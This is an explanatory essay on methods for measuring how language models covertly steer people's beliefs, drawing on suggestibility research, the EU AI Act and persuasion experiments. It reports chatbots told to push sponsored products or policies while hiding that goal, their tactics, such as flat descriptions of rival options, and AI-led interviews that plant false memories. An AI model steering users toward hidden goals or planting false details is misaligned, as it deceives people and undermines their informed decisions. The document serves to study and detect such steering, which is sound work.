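# Measuring covert steering of human beliefs by language models with methods from suggestibility research

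## Persuasion, covert steering and suggestion

Covert steering means moving a person's beliefs toward an undisclosed goal. Salesmen, campaigners and friends have always done it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now do it too, in private and with very many people at once. It is hard to measure because a conversation that steers someone can look exactly like ordinary help, even to the person in it. Psychologists faced a similar difficulty in the 1970s, when they began to study how the wording of a question changes what a witness reports. Their work grew into suggestibility research, which has methods for detecting influence that people do not notice.

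Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's chatbot which of two water filters to buy. The retailer has instructed the chatbot to favour filter A. The instruction is in the system prompt, the text that a company gives a model before the conversation and that users normally never see. The chatbot mentions A's low price first and dwells on the cost of B's replacement cartridges. Everything it says is true, but the shopper buys A believing that the advice was impartial.

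Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence on belief or behaviour, so what the assistant did counts as persuasion. If the assistant had first said that the shop wanted to sell more of A, the same facts in the same order would have been open persuasion, because the shopper could have seen the aim and weighed it. Some philosophers use the word only for changing minds by giving reasons, but experimenters tend to use it more broadly. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts manipulation as one kind of persuasion.

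The original case is covert steering because the assistant had a hidden goal and the shopper's opinion moved toward it. Covert steering requires neither deception nor manipulation, though small changes to the case would add them. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as the assistant would do if it falsely claimed that the maker had recalled filter B. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. The assistant would be manipulating the shopper if it invoked the health of the shopper's baby so insistently that the shopper stopped comparing the two filters.

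### Must manipulation be hidden?

Some philosophers would call the original case manipulation as well, because they think all manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. An influence is hidden, in their sense, if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This view is appealing because people who argue with you or threaten you do it openly, and afterwards you know why you acted as you did. Once you know that someone is trying to influence you, you can also take that into account and discount what you hear.

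In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk thinks that manipulation does not have to be hidden, and he gives examples in which it is open. In one, borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. The guilt trip is obvious, but she cancels her plans. In another, a marketing specialist who has no plans to have children starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and who profits from it, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway.

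*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that nagging and peer pressure are also hard to overlook. It also describes Robert Noggle's 1996 account, in which manipulation does not require concealment. Noggle defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. For example, a belief should be true, and guilt should be proportionate to the offence. On this account, a father can manipulate someone by openly trying to make them feel more guilt than the offence warrants.

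Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reasonably reply that if the daughter cannot resist the guilt trip, her father has coerced her, and that if she can resist but gives in anyway, she has acted on a poor reason, but she knows what that reason was and the decision is still hers. However, this reply reclassifies cases that most people would readily call manipulation.

Klenk also gives an argument that relies less on intuitions about cases. If manipulation requires successful concealment, then a salesman who flatters a car buyer manipulates him only if the buyer is not alert enough to see through the flattery. This makes a customer who fails to notice seem partly at fault, and makes it convenient to educate customers and leave salesmen alone. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence could avoid this problem, but Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject that definition.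 He proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain response and does not care whether the chosen method shows the other person any reasons for it. By that standard, the retailer probably manipulates the shopper too. The low price of A is a real reason to buy it, but the retailer chose that price because it sells.

The filter case also differs from the usual examples of hidden influence. The shopper asked for the assistant's advice and has read every word of it, but doesn't know the assistant's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the covertness view that fits this case better. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. Iago is the familiar example, since Othello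 hears everything he says and takes it for friendship. As a definition of all manipulation, this view has trouble with the teenager who nags for a new phone, whose intention is obvious, but it very closely describes an assistant with a hidden goal.

Researchers can measure covert steering without settling the dispute over what defines manipulation. An experimenter can control whether a goal is hidden by adding or removing a sentence of disclosure, while keeping the model's instructions the same. Whether the steering bypasses reasoning can't be controlled this way. Judges have to assess it from transcripts, and they will disagree. Measuring covert steering is also worthwhile on any of these theories. Klenk, who denies that hiddenness defines manipulation, still grants that there is something worrying about keeping people uninformed on matters that concern their own lives. The measurement doesn't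 show that the steering is wrong, however, since a friend who steers the conversation away from a surprise party also has a hidden goal.

### The founding experiments on suggestion

Early suggestibility researchers studied a more ordinary kind of concealment, the information that can be hidden in a question. A witness who is busy answering may absorb this information without examining it.

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film the students answered several questions, including one about the cars' speed. Nine students read "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Four other groups of nine read the same question with "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted" in place of "hit". The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour with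 "smashed", 34 with "hit" and 32 with "contacted". The students were poor judges of speed. Some of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the average estimate was nearly 38 miles per hour for a crash at 20 and 36 for a crash at 40.

The verb may have changed the students' speed estimates without altering their memory, since a student who hesitates between 30 and 40 may choose the number that fits the verb. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film of a multiple-car accident. Fifty were asked the speed question with "smashed", fifty were asked it with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them answered new questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass, which the film did not contain. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said they had, more than twice as many as in the "hit" group (seven)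 or the group without a speed question (six). The other 34 students in the "smashed" group correctly said they had not.

Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, moved from studying loaded verbs to studying questions that mention nonexistent objects. In one experiment, 150 students watched a film of a white sports car driving through the countryside. Half were then asked how fast the car was going when it passed the barn while travelling along the country road, although the film showed no barn. The other half were asked the same question without the barn. A week later, 17.3 per cent of the students whose question had mentioned a barn said they had seen one, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others.

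This question is misleading in the strict sense, because it takes a false detail for granted and asks about something else. But any mention of a barn might have had the same effect. A further experiment in the same paper tested this with another 150 students and five objects absent from the film. One group answered plain questions about whether they had seen the objects, another answered questions that presupposed them, and a third had no question about them. When all three groups were asked about the objects a week later, the average rate of false reports was 8 per cent with no earlier question, 16 per cent after the plain questions and 29 per cent after the presupposing ones. Without the group that got the plain questions, Loftus would have attributed the whole increase to the presupposition, when part of it came from mentioning the objects at all.

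Out of such studies came a standard procedure, the misinformation experiment, which has three stages:

1. Participants witness an event, usually on film or in a series of slides.
2. After a delay they meet misleading information about it, in a question or a written account. A comparison group gets the same material without the false detail.
3. Everyone takes a memory test on the original event.

The misinformation effect is error in people's reports of an event that comes from false information they met after it. In the best-known experiment, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns (*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, 1978) showed students slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign. A later question mentioned either the right sign or the wrong one, and the students then chose which of two slides they had seen. 75 per cent chose correctly when the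 question had mentioned the right sign, but only 41 per cent did when it had mentioned the wrong one, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

One variation comes especially close to the problem of a hidden goal. In *Leading Questions and Memory*, David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw (1980) showed people slides of a car accident and then gave them misleading information about it. They told some participants that the information came from a lawyer representing one of the drivers, and gave others the same information without a source. Participants tended to reject the false details when they knew the details came from the lawyer, who had an interest in the matter, and to accept them when no source was given.

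### Suggestibility as a difference between persons

Loftus's experiments compare averages. They show how many more people report the barn when the question mentions one, but not why 17 per cent accepted it and the rest did not. A second line of research studies these differences between people. It grew out of concern about police interviews and false confessions, and its central figure is the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, whose scale scores how far a person gives in to misleading questions and to criticism of their answers.

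This tradition rests on a definition from Gudjonsson and Noel Clark (1986). In *Suggestibility in Police Interrogation*, they defined interrogative suggestibility as the extent to which, "within a closed social interaction, people come to ...", so that their later responses change. The definition requires a social interaction closed to outsiders, a questioning procedure, a suggestive message, acceptance of that message, and a response that an observer can record. In the accompanying model, people are most open to suggestion when they are uncertain of the answer, trust the questioner, and feel that they ought to know.

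Much of this describes a conversation with a chatbot. The exchange is closed, since usually nobody else is reading it. People go to an assistant when they are uncertain, and many trust it. The formal questioning fits less well. In a police interview the questioner controls the exchange and the witness answers, whereas a shopper who wants advice asks most of the questions. Gudjonsson and Clark's definition therefore applies most directly when a model conducts an interview, such as taking a statement or asking about someone's symptoms, and applies only by extension when the model gives advice.

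### What carries over to language models

In a misinformation experiment, the experimenter creates the event, which makes errors easy to identify. Because Loftus knew that the film showed no barn, she could count every report of one as an error without judging whether the witness had been reasonable. She also controlled the size of the suggestion, which could be one verb, one false clause or a whole misleading paragraph. A comparison group showed how many people would have made the mistake anyway. The method works just as well when a language model asks the questions. Researchers can show people a film, have a model interview them about it with or without a false detail, and count the errors.

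Informed people disagree about most of the beliefs that anyone would want to steer, such as whether filter A is the better buy or whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre, so researchers have no list of errors to count. They can still measure how far opinions move and in which direction, but a shift in opinion is not a mistake in the way that falsely remembering a barn is, because good arguments ought to shift opinions. Evidence of steering has to come from a comparison with people who had a similar conversation without the hidden goal.

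The dose of suggestion is also harder to control. Every student in Loftus's barn group read the same sentence. A model with a hidden goal writes its replies during the conversation, so one participant may get three mild hints and another a sales pitch. The experimenter controls the instruction to the model, but what each participant reads depends partly on how that participant behaves.

Researchers can partly remedy this by building a choice in which one option is worse on every feature that matters, then giving the model the hidden goal of promoting that option. A participant who ends up preferring it has made something close to an error. But real products, and especially real policies, are seldom worse than their alternatives on every one of these features.

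### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that employs "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if certain conditions hold. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leading them to a choice they "would not have otherwise taken". The ban applies only if this "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" somebody "significant harm".

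The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the Article 5 bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement of any of them. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that leaves the wording on manipulation unchanged and adds bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary.

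The main official guidance on what that wording means is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, as *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, makes clear. Their position is closer to Klenk's than to that of Susser and colleagues in the philosophers' dispute. Subliminal techniques are covert by nature, but the ban also covers manipulative techniques that people notice and still cannot resist. No human has to intend the manipulation for the ban to apply, since a model may learn such techniques in training.

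A test meant to show a breach of the ban would have to involve a system that is on the market or in use, and a laboratory result would count only as far as the set-up resembles the product. The test would also have to identify a forbidden technique and include a comparison group of similar people whom the technique did not reach, to show what people would otherwise have decided. A change of opinion would not be enough, because the European Commission places lawful persuasion outside the ban and looks for a substantial loss of the ability to make an informed decision. The Commission counts the AI system's possible effects on a person's own behaviour among the things an informed person should understand, and a shopper who does not know that the assistant has a sales target arguably lacks that understanding.

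Harm is the hardest condition to test. The guidelines refer to serious damage to health, mental well-being or finances, and buying an overpriced water filter does not qualify. Researchers have to work with small stakes because, as Akbulut and colleagues observe, it would be indefensible to inflict real harm on participants. Legally, however, the harm need not have happened yet. The European Commission accepts a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted decision to a likely harm, judged in the light of existing scientific knowledge and methods. An experiment on covert steering can supply evidence for the link from the technique to the decision, but the likelihood of serious harm has to be established from what is at stake where people actually use the system.

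## Choosing comparison groups that separate covert steering from open persuasion

A city is considering charging drivers to enter its centre. A hundred residents rate their support for the charge from 0 to 100, discuss it with an assistant that has a hidden goal of raising that support, and then rate it again. On average, their support rises by ten points. This rise alone doesn't establish covert steering, because support might also have risen after a discussion with any well-informed model. It might have risen just as much if the residents had known the assistant's goal, in which case hiding it made no difference. Some residents may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

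Ordinary conversations with a model can change people's minds. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), Americans each discussed policy proposals with one of six leading models, none of which had been told to persuade them. About 44 per cent of participants said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. If someone had secretly given one of these models a goal, researchers using only a before-and-after comparison would have attributed all of that change to the goal.

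### The four arms

Researchers therefore need several groups, or arms, and they need to assign people to them at random.

| Arm | The model's instructions | What the participant knows |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Discuss the topic | There is no goal to know about |
| Disclosed | Move the person toward the goal | The goal, before the conversation starts |
| Covert | The same as in the disclosed arm | Nothing about the goal |
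| Static text | No model, only a page with the same facts | Nothing about the purpose of the text |

People in the neutral arm should discuss the same topic with the same model. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat about travel, which suited their question of how discussing a policy affects people's views. In a study of a hidden goal, a travel chat would be the wrong comparison, because the difference between the groups would include the effects of an honest conversation about the charge.

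The static text arm separates the effect of the facts from the effect of the conversation. A model arguing for the charge will mention cleaner air and faster buses, and a leaflet making the same points might change as many minds. Ideally, each reader gets the points that one participant in the covert arm heard. The leaflet should not state its purpose, or the two arms would differ in disclosure as well as format. Few experiments have all four arms, and Google DeepMind's manipulation study and PUPPET, an experiment on advice, each use their own selection of arms.

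Researchers should also randomise the direction of the goal, so that the model tries to raise support for the charge with half the participants and lower it with the other half. Otherwise, if the evidence favours the charge, an honest model and a steering model will push people the same way. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, varied the direction in an early experiment with GPT-3. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested sentences in favour of social media, some had one that argued against it, and some wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, the views of the two assisted groups differed in opposite directions from those of the people who wrote alone, each by about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of answers).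 The mere presence of an assistant could hardly have pushed people both ways, although writing alone is not a true neutral arm, since a balanced assistant might also have changed what people thought.

### What each comparison measures

Let D be the mean change in belief toward the goal in a given arm. Three differences between arms are of interest:

- D(covert) − D(neutral) is the whole effect of giving the model the goal.
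- D(disclosed) − D(neutral) is what open persuasion achieves.
- D(covert) − D(disclosed) is what concealment adds.

In an invented example, support for the charge rises by 1 point in the neutral arm, 6 in the disclosed arm and 10 in the covert arm. The increase is therefore 9 points larger in the covert arm than in the neutral arm. Open persuasion accounts for 5 of those points and concealment for the other 4. A researcher who ran only the neutral and covert arms could show that a hidden goal moved people by 9 points, but not whether hiding it made any difference.

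In the example, the model argues in only one direction. If half the participants had talked to a model with the opposite goal, the 1-point drift in the neutral arm would count toward the goal in one half and against it in the other, and would average to zero. The neutral arm would still be useful because it shows whether the model moves people more easily in one direction than the other.

Anyone who claims that concealment matters has to test D(covert) − D(disclosed) directly. It isn't enough to show that the covert arm differs significantly from the neutral arm and the disclosed arm does not, because the covert and disclosed arms could be almost the same and still fall on either side of the significance threshold. The direct test also needs more people. If individual changes in the invented study have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 80 people in each arm give an 80 per cent chance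 of detecting the 9-point effect. An equal chance of detecting the 4 points that concealment adds requires nearly 400 in each arm.

### When disclosure changes the conversation

Subtracting the disclosed arm's result from the concealed arm's isolates the effect of concealment only if disclosure changes nothing except what participants know, and it often changes more. People who learn that someone wants to change their minds may get annoyed and reject arguments they would otherwise have accepted, a response psychologists call reactance. The difference between the arms then combines reactance with sensible discounting of a partisan source. A company deciding whether to hide its goal has reason to care about both, since hiding the goal avoids both. Someone who wants to know whether concealment kept people from weighing the advice properly should count only the discounting.

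The model's behaviour may also differ between comparison groups. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time when they used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and 26.8 per cent of the time when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the chatbot was told to persuade, they chose one 61.2 per cent of the time if they did not know about the persuasion, and 55.5 per cent of the time if they were warned and saw "Sponsored" labels.

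In a further group, the chatbot was instructed both to persuade and to hide that it was doing so, and only 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5 per cent in the labelled group. The instruction to be subtle also made the sales pitch milder, so this 15-point difference is not good evidence that concealment weakens persuasion. With that instruction, the models wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, down from 67 without it, and they did less to tie sponsored books to the reader's tastes. Differences of this kind statistically accounted for over 90 per cent of the gap between the two groups that had no disclosure.

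Comparing 61.2 with 55.5 per cent gives a fairer estimate of what concealment adds, because the models wrote in nearly the same way in both groups. The difference of 5.7 points is not statistically significant, but disclosure may still have had an effect, since the standard errors are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart.

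A study can keep the model's behaviour constant by varying only what participants are told. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot. The chatbot was always instructed to argue for the policy with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, and it had no information about what the participant had been told. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a label stating that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's goal and instructions.

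Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 when participants knew the goal. After adjustment for initial support, disclosing the goal reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what concealment adds in a conversation about policy. The reduction seems to reflect discounting more than annoyance, since participants who knew the goal reported silently arguing back more but were not significantly angrier.

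The experiment had no neutral arm, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining 6.3 points an honest discussion would have produced. The "no disclosure" group was also only partly unaware of the chatbot's goal. The study presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and people in that group already leaned toward agreeing that the chatbot had been trying to influence them. The gap between the groups might have been larger if the goal had been better hidden. But the disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal, which may have put people off more than the goal itself did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the disclosure as a whole and cannot separate the effects of its parts.

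Participants can still change the conversation when the model is kept uninformed. Among people who knew the goal, 15.5 per cent openly disagreed with the chatbot at some point, compared with 7.1 per cent of those with no disclosure. The informed group also wrote slightly more messages. Because the chatbot was answering different messages, the two groups did not read quite the same arguments.

Researchers can keep the wording the same across groups by replaying recorded conversations. They save conversations from the covert arm and show them to new participants, telling only some of them the model's goal beforehand. However, these participants cannot ask about their own circumstances and may be less moved by answers written for someone else. Some studies compromise between live and replayed conversations. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tests warnings that appear during a chat, scripts 10 manipulative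 turns among the assistant's 28 and lets participants make decisions along the way. *LLMAdBench* (2026) keeps a chatbot's answer fixed and varies only where an advertisement appears and whether it has a "Sponsored" label. Live and replayed experiments have different faults, so a concealment effect is more convincing if it appears in both than in only one.

### Labels and warnings that leave out the goal

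Disclosure experiments usually tell participants that an AI wrote the text or that it may contain errors, and most don't reveal the model's goal. These weaker disclosures are poor substitutes for a comparison group that is told the goal.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a persuasive message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote every message, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved people by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label. The AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made just as little difference, but 98 per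 cent of the people without a label in that experiment already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label gave people almost no new information.

Labels affect belief more when they are on images than when they are on written arguments. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

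General warnings of bias have also had disappointing results. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed up the work on opinionated writing assistants with two experiments on more than 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while a biased AI suggested ways to complete their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants' views ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people without the AI. Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward its position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that live suggestions shifted views more than the same arguments in a static list, so the arguments alone do not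 explain the whole shift.

Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned people of the bias before and after the task, and that "nothing helped". In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, however, a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. Participants were deciding whether tissue samples showed a disease, so they could check the AI's answer against the cells. People can't check a view on the death penalty that way, and someone who knows only that an assistant may be biased doesn't know which way to correct for it.

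Knowing the direction of the bias is not always enough to counter it. A "Sponsored" label identifies the favoured product, but more than half of Salvi's warned participants still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not consider it when judging the chatbot's arguments. The tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. A label on the sponsored book does not draw attention to either tactic. People also have to notice the disclosure. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of advertising inside chatbot replies, 29 of the 60 participants who had a disclosure on their screen neither noticed it nor clicked on it.

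### Checking whether participants noticed

Steering is no longer covert for a participant who works out the model's goal, so researchers need to ask people in the covert arm what they noticed. Because pointed questions tend to suggest their own answers, researchers should start with an open question, such as what the study was about. They should then ask whether the assistant seemed to favour anything, and finally require everyone to choose the model's goal from a list.

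Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was for. About 14 per cent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, which suggests that few were trying to please the researchers. When asked whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", only 10 per cent of the people whose views matched the assistant's noticed that they were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. However, someone could easily find one-sided suggestions reasonable.

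False alarms are common too. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost 30 per cent of the people who saw no disclosure remembered seeing an AI label. Researchers should ask the neutral arm the same questions to find out how many people report a slant when there is none.

The forced choice catches people who suspect something but would not volunteer it. When the model argues for the charge with half the participants and against it with the other half, guessing is right half the time. Suppose, in another invented case, that 116 of 200 people in the covert arm choose correctly. Guessing alone would produce at least 116 correct answers in only about one in 70 such experiments, so some participants probably had some idea of the goal, even if most of them said they had noticed nothing.

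The detection figures for concealed advertising would be firmer if every participant had been asked to pick out the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues first asked whether the system had seemed biased, and 22.3 per cent of the people who met the persuasive chatbot without a disclosure said yes. Only these people were then asked to name the favoured books, and on average about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Everyone who said no scored zero, which brought overall accuracy down to 17.9 per cent, and to 9.5 per cent with the subtle chatbot. Some of those who said no may have been unsure but able to pick out the sponsored books if asked. The same caution applies to *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024), an early demonstration that a chatbot can shift what consumers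 choose, because a finding of no detection always depends on the questions that the researchers asked.

These questions should come after the final measure of belief, because asking people whether an assistant is biased makes them wary. But by then the conversation has already shaped their answers. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this dilemma for experiments in general. In a test of covert steering, it is usually better to ask late and not use the answers to decide whom to analyse.

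Dropping the participants who noticed the slant can bias the comparison with the neutral arm, even though covert steering concerns people who don't know the goal. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains why selecting people by something the experiment affects distorts the result. Using the figures from the writing assistant, suppose the covert arm has 100 people who agree with the model and 100 who disagree. If 10 of those who agree and 30 of those who disagree notice the slant, dropping them leaves 90 who agree and 70 who disagree. The neutral arm had no slant to notice, so it keeps its even split. The covert arm now has a larger share of people who favoured the goal from the start, and its average can differ from the neutral arm's for that reason alone.

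Any single question about awareness also misclassifies some people. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes this problem in studies of unconscious perception. People who noticed something may score as unaware because their attention lapsed or they misread the question. Selecting the lowest scorers includes these people, who would look more aware on a second test. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* makes the same criticism of more recent work. An effect among "unaware" participants may therefore come partly from people who were aware.

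Excluding participants can change a result. Gallegos and colleagues repeated their analysis without the participants who had not believed the label they saw, which removed 29 people from the AI-label group, 57 from the human-label group and nobody from the group without a label. The gap between the AI and human labels grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points and came close to significance. The larger gap may be a better estimate of the effect of a label that people believe, or it may reflect differences between the people who remained in each group.

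A safer way to allow for people who miss a disclosure is to keep everyone in the analysis and divide the average effect by the increase in recall. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 79.1 per cent of the people who saw the chatbot's goal could recall it later, while 1.4 per cent of those who saw only the AI label falsely recalled a goal. The disclosure therefore raised recall by about 78 percentage points. The researchers divided the average reduction in persuasion, 6.7 points in this comparison, by 0.78, which gives about 8.6 points for the people in whom the disclosure registered. This assumes that the disclosure had no effect on anyone who failed to recall it, which is doubtful, since a person can become wary and then forget why.

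### Whether people keep the view once they know the goal

Researchers can also reveal the goal afterwards and see whether people stand by their new opinion. If the shopper from the water-filter case learns of the retailer's instructions and still prefers filter A, the steering wronged her less than if she wants a refund.

Salvi and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Participants chose a book, then could keep it or take a dollar instead, and 30 to 39 per cent of each group kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points among people who had used the search page, 3.2 among those who had used the neutral chatbot, and about 5 in each persuasive-chatbot group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, because most people who had kept their book the first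 time kept it again.

The evidence for that is weak. Only about a third of participants had kept their book at first, so a fall of five percentage points means roughly one in seven of them gave it up. Participants could not swap their book for another, so someone who wished they had chosen differently might still have kept a book they thought was worth more than a dollar. The fall was also just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels all along, so it cannot isolate the effect of concealment.

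Keeping a view after learning the model's goal is weak evidence of endorsing it. People like to be consistent, and they may remember an argument's conclusion but forget its source, a problem memory researchers also face when they warn witnesses after misinformation. Dropping the view is equally ambiguous, because irritated people may reject good arguments along with bad ones. The disclosed arm is a better standard. In the invented example, support for the charge rose by 10 points in the covert arm and 6 in the disclosed arm. If learning the goal late works as well as learning it early, the covert arm's increase should fall to about 6 points after disclosure. If it stays at 10, late disclosure has not undone what concealment added. If it drops to 1, people have also discarded most of what open persuasion would have achieved.

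### Whether the change matches informed deliberation

Researchers can also compare the shift with what people conclude after thinking a question through. DeliberationBench does this, taking its standard from deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. People who disagree about a policy can still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

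Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 people talk to a model, three-quarters of them about a set of these proposals and the rest about travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with a model. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals and for those about chatbots, but did not appear among the people who talked about travel.

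The deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans about 0.3 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10, but talking to a model left the gap between the parties unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because models tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

This standard has acknowledged weaknesses. Someone has to choose the briefing material and the experts. Opinions and facts change after a poll, and a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did. A model and a poll could also shift opinions in the same direction through different processes.

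None of the models in the study had a hidden goal, so nobody knows whether the benchmark would detect one. A company that steered people on only one of the 65 proposals would barely change the overall association. If the company's goal also matched what people favour after deliberation, the steering would make the model look better on the benchmark. Randomising the direction of the goal would help here too, because a model that moves people as easily away from the deliberated view as toward it is following its instructions rather than the evidence. An outside tester who can't see the instructions can still check individual proposals. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating any large divergence separately, and consider it especially worrying when the shift would benefit the model's developer.

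## Testing a model with misleading questions about a witnessed event

Researchers can check memories of a filmed event against the recording, so a model's influence is easier to test in a misinformation experiment than in a debate about a congestion charge. In this version of the experiment, the model asks the misleading questions.

### Building the test

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, ran the best-known test of this kind with a language model in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). Their materials show how such a test works and what can go wrong in building one.

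The event needs a complete record. Chan and colleagues used a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a supermarket. Participants could not pause it. As a cover story, the researchers said they were studying what happens when people view footage of a crime. Using two or three events would be safer than using one, because results from a single video may depend on its peculiarities, such as how clearly the robbers' clothes show.

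Chan and colleagues wrote 25 yes-or-no questions for the interview, five of which contained a false detail presented as fact. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The false details in the other four were a knife, a backpack for the cash, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. The 20 ordinary questions made the misleading ones less noticeable.

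A stronger design would have two forms of every critical question, with and without the false clause, and give each participant some of both. Half the participants would hear a false detail about a car and the other half one about a tattoo, so each half would serve as the comparison group for the other's false details.

The memory test then asks about each false detail directly, for example whether the participant saw the robbers arrive by car. Chan and colleagues used a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes) and counted anything above 4 as a false memory, so a hesitant 5 counted as much as a 7. The right answer to all five critical questions was no, so someone who tends to say yes looks suggestible. Researchers can check for this by also asking about false details that nobody has mentioned, such as a dog outside the shop. If the interview makes people report the dog too, it has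 made them more likely to say yes in general.

It also helps to ask people to describe the event freely before the test itself introduces any false details. In *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, a 2026 study of eyewitness reports, participants described a video in as much detail as they could, then answered seven ordinary questions and four misleading ones, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

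Researchers should pilot the test items to find and remove bad ones. Some pilot participants should watch the video and take the memory test with no interview in between. If a third of them already remember a backpack, the backpack is a poor choice of false detail. Others should take the test without having seen the video, to identify details that people would guess anyway. Most people may assume, for example, that robbers come by car. Researchers should also run several dozen trial interviews with the model and read the transcripts, to make sure that it asks the critical questions as written and does not correct the false details itself.

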